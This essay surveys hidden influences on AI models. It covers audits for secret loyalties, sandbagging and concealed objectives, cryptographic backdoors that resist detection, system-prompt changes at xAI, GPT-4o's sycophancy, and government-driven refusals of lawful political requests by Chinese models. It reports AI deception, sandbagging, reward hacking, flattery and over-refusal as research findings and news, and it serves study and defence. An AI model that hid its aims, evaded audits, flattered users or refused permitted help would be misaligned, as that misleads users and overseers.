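Broad loyalties are probably the hardest to find by reading a model's answers, since each answer may pass for reasonable advice. But such a loyalty has to benefit somebody, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders can use this. An auditor could list everyone who had access to the training and something to gain, then compare how the model treats each of them with how it treats their rivals.

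### Anthropic's auditing experiment

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model without knowing what to look for. Its researchers trained a model to pursue the objective and to conceal it when asked about it. The objective was a form of *reward hacking*, which means seeking a high score from the program that rates a model's answers during training, even where the program's rating is wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model and three found the objective.

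Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that under realistic conditions, asking the model directly never revealed its hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders could recover it. These tools break down a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, into features that people can label, such as "criticism of government".

Four teams is a small sample, and a team can't repeat the investigation once it knows the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents repeat it. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were key to success. In one investigation,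 an agent looked inside a model, guessed that it recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed the guess by talking to it. The rates may be unrepresentative because Anthropic developed the agents on the same task it used to score them.

### What auditors gain from weights and training data

The experiment involved one model with one secret. To compare tools more widely, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty that showed as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It had ten guesses per run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right, which is a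 generous standard.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which also relied only on what the model wrote, reached 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. With these tools, a second AI wrote many varied openings, and the model had to continue them as plain text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply that had been started for it. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse. On average, they gave a clear benefit for only one of the four kinds of model, raising success there from 40.2% to 46.9%.

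This result and the 2025 one seem to conflict because the two experiments tested different things. Sheshadri's investigator could not search the training data, which was one of the two keys in Anthropic's experiment. It also used its tools badly, and evidence in the weights is only useful to an auditor who knows what to do with it. In one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of programming problems, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. With another model, biased against AI regulation, the same tool raised successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

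An outside auditor would need the provider's permission to use most of the tools that worked best. A chat window doesn't normally let anyone write the beginning of the model's reply or make the model write the user's side of the conversation, so these results don't mean that customers could do the audit themselves.

A more basic limit on reading a model's internals is that its activations may hold no trace of a secret it isn't using. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep secrets and found that their activations could reveal a secret even when the answer didn't. But a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so auditors who have the weights still need to ask a question that makes the model use it.

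In *AuditBench*, how the researchers trained a model affected the investigator's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest kind of model and 22.2% with the hardest. For the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a real attacker's model would resemble.

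Human auditors can do badly too, even with access to the weights. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute with models that deliberately underperformed on some tests, known as *sandbagging*. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, question the models and inspect their activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they got two of the five right, when coin flips would get two or three. Five models are too few for a reliable error rate, but the false positives are worrying because a developer has little reason to act on an audit that also flags most normal models.

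Auditors do much better when the model doesn't try to hide its aim. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent on five models. The pair caught all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and cleared the two harmless ones. Anthropic hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so the result is good evidence that auditors can catch clumsy tampering but only weak evidence that they can catch careful tampering.

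All these success rates depend on test models, and planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that affect the audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 models with planted quirks. One common tool for reading internals worked better on models whose general ability was closer to the original's, so tests on damaged models may make the tool look worse than it is. Narrow training can also leave obvious traces in the activations, which makes a tool look better than it is. For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained models to show biases that a medical chatbot might pick up, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An auditor's chance of finding these biases also varied with how well the model had kept its original abilities.

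Auditors can search the training data for the cause of a hidden aim without provoking the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger found that tests from outside largely failed to detect a narrow secret loyalty, while a check of the training data detected it. But Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass screening. Auditors also need to be sure that they have the real data, because an insider who can add examples to a dataset may be able to delete them afterwards undetected, unless the company published a cryptographic commitment to the dataset before training on it.

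### A backdoor that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can contain backdoors that no practical audit can find, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that hires a contractor to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into two groups, in this case loan applications to approve and to refuse. The contractor delivers an accurate model with a backdoor: using a secret key, the contractor can reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster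 than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so the definition rules out detection by any test that anyone could run in practice on a large enough model.

Their first theorem holds however the classifier was trained, but only if the bank can do no more than submit applications and read the decisions. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The contractor adds a digital signature check to the model. The check treats a small part of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest, and if the signature is valid, the model reverses its decision. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could test applications for years without setting off the backdoor. Seeing a few doctored applications wouldn't help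 it make another. If the bank had the weights, it might spot the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, but it still couldn't find an application that sets off the backdoor.

The second theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. Even with all the weights and the training data, the bank can't tell whether there is a backdoor. The proof concerns *random Fourier features*, a method that trains a network with a single hidden layer. The method draws many waves at random, learns a weight for each, and adds up the weighted waves. A positive total means "approve". The contractor runs exactly this method on the agreed data and cheats only in drawing the random numbers. It draws them so that adding the secret key to an application shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which turns peaks into troughs.

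Suppose a loan application gives weighted waves of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4. They add up to 0.9, so the model approves the loan. Adding the key changes them to roughly −0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, which add up to about −0.9, so the model refuses it.

To tell the rigged numbers from unrigged ones, the bank would have to solve problems about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network, also with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. With these backdoors, though, anyone who obtains an application from before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other.

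Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. This is a fair warning to anyone who buys a model from a stranger, but the theorem about full access doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers and are trained by adjusting weights throughout the network. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers would survive such training. It does show that a backdoor based on digital signatures can survive further training, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

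Later work has moved closer to language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) focuses on obfuscated models, which someone has scrambled to hide how they work. Developers don't normally scramble a chatbot's weights this way, so an auditor might ask why someone had. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also lists work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They designed the backdoor so that even an auditor with the weights couldn't trigger it. This is weaker than being undetectable, because the auditor might still notice something odd.

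### Limits on the attacker, and removal without detection

Kaneko's own theorem concerns attackers who can only poison the training data, and it favours the defender. An attacker can plant a backdoor through labelled examples only if the model learns from them which inputs are triggers. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn.

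Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders did so with 85% to 93%. Under a harder rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, the backdoored models and the defenders both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

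But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and in practice most of the effort goes into finding one. Kaneko tried an existing search tool that uses the weights to look for triggers. It found usable examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight phrases, but began to fail at nine. The search was also easier because the tool was given the malicious reply to look for. The theorem doesn't apply to people who edit the weights or rig the random numbers. A contractor or an engineer can do those things, while an outsider who posts text on the web can't, so the result is much less reassuring about insiders.

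Another response is to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs. To find 20 + 30 safely, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks the program for 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which wraps round to 73. The user then asks for 77 + 73, which cancels out the random number and gives 150, or 50 after dropping the first digit. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, so after many repetitions with new random numbers the most common result is almost certainly correct. An attacker who has corrupted the sum 20 + 30 gains nothing, because the user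 almost never asks for it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some machine learning models and don't require seeing the weights. The model must be accurate on most inputs, which the user can test, and the correct answers must follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a weighted sum or a small decision tree. The cleaned model then gives essentially the same answers whether or not the original had a backdoor, though it can still make ordinary mistakes.

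A credit score might follow a pattern like that, but nobody knows a way to turn "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" into random questions about other drugs whose answers combine into the right one. Asking the same question in slightly different words and taking the most common answer doesn't solve this, because an attacker who cares about that question can corrupt the answers to all the similar versions too. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open which other real tasks have a suitable structure. For large language models, nobody has proved that an attacker can hide an undetectable backdoor in ordinary training, and nobody has a method that is guaranteed to remove one.

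The 2022 paper also suggests checking the training itself. A client could demand proof that the contractor ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, if the client supplies the random numbers or can verify that they were generated honestly. This helps a client who knows exactly what training they want and only needs somebody else's computers, but not yet one who relies on the contractor's expertise to decide how to train the model. People who use a commercial chatbot are in a weaker position still, because the company chooses the data, the procedure and the random numbers, and hasn't agreed with them on a specification that anyone could check.

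## Changes made by the provider: instructions, updates and advertising

A company that runs its own model can change the model's answers by editing the system prompt, without poisoning training data or retraining. A new line can be written in a minute, reaches every user as soon as the company deploys it, and can be removed just as quickly. An outsider who plants text on the web has to get it past the filters and then wait for the next model.

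A provider can change how a model answers a factual question for every user by adding one sentence to its system prompt. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump is president and took office on 20 January 2025. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that without this line the model would deny that Trump is president, because of its knowledge cutoff and what it had learned about his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line from Opus 4.7, whose knowledge runs to January 2026.

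A provider can create a whole product with a longer prompt. OpenAI used system instructions to build ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through homework without doing it for them. Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* includes the text of these instructions. He asked ChatGPT for it in several ways and got the same result each time.

### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it privately or tag it in posts on Musk's social network X, where it replies in public. Thousands of people can therefore see and discuss a strange reply, which is probably why so much is known about changes to Grok's prompt.

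The first incident came in February 2025, when a user asked Grok 3 to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to show the instructions behind its answer (Euronews, 2025). Grok replied that it lacked the data to name anyone definitively, though Musk was "a notable contender". Its instructions included one to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. If the user had not asked to see the instructions, the reply would have looked like an ordinary gap in the chatbot's knowledge.

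xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed the change "because they thought it would help". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the company reversed it once users reported it. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, adds that xAI blamed someone who had come from OpenAI, and describes the censorship as brief. Euronews checked the repair and found that Grok now answered the question with Musk's name.

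At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The bot began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC got the same kind of reply. When CNBC asked Grok whether it was programmed to promote the claim, Grok denied it. A chatbot can evidently deny instructions it has or report ones it doesn't have, so the accurate answer the February user got was partly luck.

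The May episode lasted several hours. xAI said that the unauthorised change had bypassed its review process, but didn't say who had made it or what had happened to them. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found that the prompts xAI then published contained mostly technical instructions and nothing that would influence the content of answers, so they didn't help in reconstructing the incident.

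In both cases xAI's defence was that the change was unauthorised, which outsiders can't check. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the February instruction as an order from the company itself. It also treats the February case as potentially the more sinister. This seems right, because people who ask about baseball and read about South Africa know that something has gone wrong, while people whose answer is missing a few sources don't.

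### July 2025, and a published prompt that pointed to the wrong lines

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed the prompt again, this time in the published text. It instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that users soon complained of a shift to the right, which Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI attributed to the new instructions. MS NOW quotes the sentence that followed the one about the media: "No need to repeat this to the user." This made people less likely to learn of the instruction from Grok's answers, although it was public on GitHub.

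Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a further update went live. Over the next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off after 16 hours. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A few days later xAI apologised and gave a different and much more detailed account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. xAI said the update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. It ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed, and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The third told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it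 to produce more hate speech in threads that already contained it.

Anyone who had tried to diagnose the problem from the published prompt would have picked other lines. On 10 July, Willison's best guess was the passage about biased media and politically incorrect claims. After xAI's apology, he searched the history of the published prompts, and he reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in it. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested automating this. Automation would help with forgotten updates, but it would help with the July fault only if it copied the complete text that the model receives, because xAI said the harmful lines came in through a separate piece of code.

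The prompt may not be the full explanation either. Willison also relays Ian Bicking's objection that a small change of prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If he is right, the three lines triggered behavior that Grok's training had left possible. xAI's ablations are compatible with this, since they tested the instructions on only one model.

A week later xAI used the same tool to stop Grok 4 from searching for Musk's opinions. Grok 4 had also been searching for its own surname, though it has none, and finding jokes about MechaHitler. xAI added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It also instructed Grok, in another line, not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI published both changes.

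### What the published prompts made measurable

Although incomplete, the published prompts allowed an unusually direct experiment. The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, the connection that lets programs use a model. Reporters placed xAI's old prompts before the questions, one version at a time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that, when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the prompt of 16 May declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the prompt of early July, it answered that data associated the left with more violent incidents. Between those two dates, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over an answer about right-wing violence and promised a fix.

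By 11 July the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times's summary in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, the first change after the MechaHitler episode had pushed answers clearly to the left, and xAI undid it within days. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, much like those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

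This is good evidence that the prompt caused the slant, because the instructions changed while the questions stayed the same. It is also evidence that a prompt gives imprecise control over answers, since xAI presumably didn't intend a third of them to go the other way. The test can't capture prompt lines that xAI never published, so it may well miss part of what users of X saw at the time.

Some of these changes came from the top of the company rather than from a rogue employee. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk announced that he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). It is less clear whether this change passes the disclosure test. Musk announced it in public, but someone who asked the question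 a week later would see only the new answer, from a company that advertises political neutrality. I think a change fails the test when the answer itself is misleading about its origin, as this one is.

Later incidents came with less explanation. In November 2025, a few days after the Grok 4.1 update, Grok began rating Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that the questions were mostly straightforward. Musk blamed users for manipulating Grok, posts disappeared, and xAI didn't answer questions about the cause, which could have been the prompt, the new weights or, less plausibly, the users. In August 2026 users did manipulate Grok, by putting accusations against Musk in their profiles and asking it to repeat them. That same month DiResta and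 Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, reported an unannounced change at xAI's machine-written encyclopedia.

xAI also seems to have let its promise to publish prompts lapse. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited it with releasing them regularly. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks code projects, showed in late May 2026 that the last change to xAI's collection was six months old. That is weak evidence on its own, since a prompt can stay the same for six months, but with Grok's record it would be surprising.

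### How an update taught ChatGPT to flatter

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind was an accident in training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. In the last stage of training, several *reward signals* score the model's answers, for example on correctness, safety or whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

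Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer about a bad business plan scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody wants it. OpenAI hasn't published the real weighting, and it thinks other changes in the update, including one to how ChatGPT uses its memory of past conversations, may have contributed.

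The update passed its automated tests, which covered mathematics, coding, general chat and safety, because none of them measured flattery. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had just shaped the model, so it was unlikely to reveal the flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company overruled them because of the positive test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

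OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt, which removed much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The update was careless tampering by the definition used here, because OpenAI had authorised the release but not the effect, and its own Model Spec discourages sycophancy. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

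OpenAI was able to stop its model from encouraging people's worst ideas by using the same power that lets xAI suppress an answer overnight. If OpenAI had needed a week of outside review before changing the prompt, hundreds of millions of people would have kept using the flattering version during that week. Any rule about who must approve a change therefore needs an exception for emergencies, preferably one that leaves a record. The rollback also depended on OpenAI having kept the old weights, which are inexpensive to store.

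Providers still can't fix a fault until someone notices it. The worst of these faults lasted only hours or days because they were conspicuous. A slight bias towards one brand of painkiller would be less obvious, so nobody would rush to fix it.

### Advertising and other commercial influence

OpenAI has promised to label advertisements in ChatGPT and to keep them from influencing its answers. A labelled box beside an answer is easy to recognise, and if OpenAI keeps its promise, the answer is the same with or without it. Advertising is a harder problem when it changes the wording of the answer. A provider could do this most easily by adding a line to the system prompt, such as an instruction to mention a sponsor's product first.

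Published prompts already contain commercial decisions, though as far as anyone knows, nobody has paid for them. Willison found a long new section in the September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 that forbids reproducing song lyrics. Two music publishers had sued Anthropic days before, and he doubts that the timing was a coincidence. The same prompt directs people with questions about illegal drugs to three named websites. No earlier Claude prompt on record had included the address of a site outside Anthropic, and he wonders whether the three sites will see a jump in visits. There is a good safety reason for that line, but it shows how little text it takes to direct readers to a particular organisation and how easily a company could sell the space.

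Anthropic also gives Claude a tool named "recommend_claude_apps", which appears in a list of 23 tools that Willison obtained from the model in April 2026. Most people would expect a company's chatbot to suggest the company's other products, so this is not a serious concern. However, Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tools' descriptions, so a reader has to ask Claude when it is supposed to recommend the apps.

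A provider could keep advertisers out of the prompt and still let revenue shape the answers through training. If a reward signal included clicks, purchases or time spent in the app, the model would learn whatever wording produced them, just as GPT-4o learned to flatter, and no employee would have to write "recommend this brand". After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and less to immediate reactions. That is a better target, but satisfied customers can also be profitable, and outsiders can't see the reward signals.

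Users may not notice when a provider's changes make answers worse. The A/B test of GPT-4o suggests that people can like an answer for the very quality that makes it worse. Sponsored recommendations can also be hard to detect because each answer looks normal on its own. Suppose a chatbot normally recommends a certain painkiller in 30% of answers about back pain, and sponsorship raises this to 45%. An auditor comparing sponsored and unsponsored versions would need about 160 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A user who asks once could not detect it, and neither could an auditor who had no unsponsored version for comparison.

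### What readers can check against published prompts and rules

Few companies publish their system prompts. In its November 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were not transparent about the prompts of their leading models. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in the report they send the EU's AI Office on each model. A regulator may therefore see prompts that users can't.

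Anthropic's archive of Claude's prompts goes back to 2024, so readers can compare versions. In April 2026 the prompt gained a rule against giving precise diet or exercise figures to users showing signs of disordered eating. The September prompt tells Claude to keep disclaimers and caveats brief and to spend most of the response on the main answer. If Claude's warning about warfarin and ibuprofen got shorter that month, a reader would have a plausible explanation and could complain about the policy. Willison has automated the comparison and uses an OpenAI model to write the summaries, because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise instructions that may be affecting its opinions.

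Comparing versions can also mislead. The prompt for Fable 5 contained rules for when Claude may end an abusive conversation, which are missing from the prompt for Fable 5.1. According to Claude, such rules are in one of the unpublished blocks mentioned earlier, so Anthropic may not have dropped them. The archive also doesn't cover Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's products for programming and office tasks, or businesses that use Claude through the API.

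Those businesses may not know all the text their chatbot receives. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without giving it any instructions, and got the right one, which some hidden text must have supplied. Another user extracted what appears to be the rest of that text, including a setting that keeps answers short, 3 on a scale of 10. A hospital that wrote its own careful prompt for drug questions would have been adding it to instructions it had never seen, and short answers can leave out warnings.

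Even a complete prompt published on a website doesn't prove that the model received that prompt. In July 2025, the model had demonstrably received more than the published text. Asking the model for its prompt is a useful check, and getting the same text several times makes it less likely that the model made it up, but this isn't proof. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its prompt, it refused, which looked like secrecy but may have been a display fault. Text that Grok 4 Heavy did reveal may have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok prompt. A cryptographic commitment could at least stop a company from later altering its record of past prompts.

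Published behaviour rules set out what a model is supposed to do, which gives readers a standard for complaints. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Because the Model Spec discourages sycophancy, nobody had to argue about whether OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to be so flattering. Specific rules work best for this, because it is much easier to test whether a chatbot praises a terrible business plan than whether it has good judgement.

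When a model breaks a rule, the reader still can't tell why, because a bad reward signal, a hidden instruction and chance can all produce the same answer. The company may not have tested whether the model follows the rule, either. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no launch test for it, and has since promised to build such tests. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta has committed to publishing a specification for each of its most advanced models, together with evaluations of how well the model follows it. This would be more useful than a specification alone, although Meta would be evaluating its own models. The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that they are truthful. xAI, which had answered its survey for earlier editions, didn't answer this one.

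Much of what shapes an answer appears in neither kind of document. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies still disclose little about their training data, and that Google, OpenAI and xAI, among others, scored zero for basic information about their models. A reward signal made ChatGPT flatter half a billion people, and a company can keep such signals secret even when it publishes the full prompt.

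## Government rules that change what chatbots say

Providers sometimes change their models' answers because a government requires it. *That Violates My Policies*, a 2025 report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examines AI laws in the United States, the European Union, China, India, Brazil and South Korea, along with the practices of eight AI companies. The 2026 edition brings the coverage to 12 countries and regions. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, by one of the researchers, Calvet-Bademunt (2026), reports that governments often rely on existing rules, such as national security or anti-state propaganda laws. A review of new AI laws alone would therefore miss much of the pressure.

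### From a legal phrase to a trained refusal

China has unusually detailed content rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as requiring providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. The measures do not require providers to tell users that a rule has shaped an answer.

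In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical standard that sets specific requirements for AI developers. Before collecting text from a source, a developer must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The developer must also keep a list of about 10,000 keywords for screening and write at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse. The model has to refuse 95% of those drawn for a test. For another 500 questions, on subjects such as China's political system and history, the model may refuse no more than 5%. A company therefore can't comply by blocking everything about China, and has to train the model to give acceptable answers.

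A refusal can also come from a filter outside the model. Liu and colleagues encountered one when Qwen, Alibaba's model, returned an error from its content review instead of an answer. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer avoids the filter, but not the effects of the model's training.

### What Chinese models refuse and what they leave out

Liu and colleagues tested four Chinese models, four American ones and two small models with downloadable weights. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in Chinese, foreign and invented cities, changing only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% about foreign countries and 28.5% about invented places. The Chinese model Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when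 the cities were Chinese it pointed the user to official channels.

Changing only the place is much more informative than counting refusals. When the researchers simply compared Chinese and American models on harmful requests, the Chinese models seemed more cautious about politics in particular, by 18.4 percentage points. But with only eight models, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

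The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that could bring people together. Earlier research found that Chinese censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could lead to collective action. The models refused 33% of requests to express a political opinion and 60% of requests to organise other people, and 54% even when the organising was in support of the government. Their refusals were broader than the censorship, since they also refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government. They did not refuse these because they mistook criticism for organising. When asked to classify such criticism instead of helping with it, three of the four models correctly labelled it as involving no organising 95% of the time.

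In Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from about 62 points to about 20. But the models deflected in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% of their English ones, by mentioning official channels or hedging heavily without giving the help. Counting only refusals could therefore make the models seem more open in Chinese. The cap on refusals in China's standard may give companies a reason to prefer deflection, though nobody has shown that it does.

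Omissions are even harder to notice. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's answers with the reasoning it writes before them. The paper found few outright refusals, but the answers often left out or reworded sensitive material from the reasoning. Any answer leaves out some of the reasoning behind it, but the differences were largest for politically sensitive questions, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language.

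Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese law caused the refusals they measured. Companies may make their models refuse too much because they don't know what the law prohibits. Safety training on other subjects may have made the models refuse political questions too, or the models may have learned to refuse from their training text. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that a model sometimes declines to discuss a politician simply because it doesn't know who the person is.

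### Court orders, purchasing conditions and warnings

A court can also hide an answer after a chatbot has given it. In July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access to around 50 of Grok's posts on the grounds that they insulted Turkey's founder, its president and religious values, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). The court relied on speech laws that predate chatbots. Its order hid those posts but left the model unchanged, so Grok could still write the same thing if someone else asked.

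X normally replaces a post it withholds with a notice that names the country, so readers in Turkey can at least see that something is missing, though they may not learn why. Inforrm's *Global Freedom of Expression, Columbia University* (2026) reproduces a newsletter in which the Turkish law scholar Yaman Akdeniz calls X "secretive" about blocking decisions. Orders in September 2026 affected at least 1,270 accounts, and X complied with at least 90% of them. Those accounts belonged to people and organisations, not to Grok, but they show how readily X, which also displays Grok's posts, obeys such orders.

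The United States government has set rules for the chatbots it buys. President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", also from July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It binds companies only through their contracts, so a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. The order uses diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, which critics take as evidence that the order itself isn't neutral. But its disclosure rule bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them.

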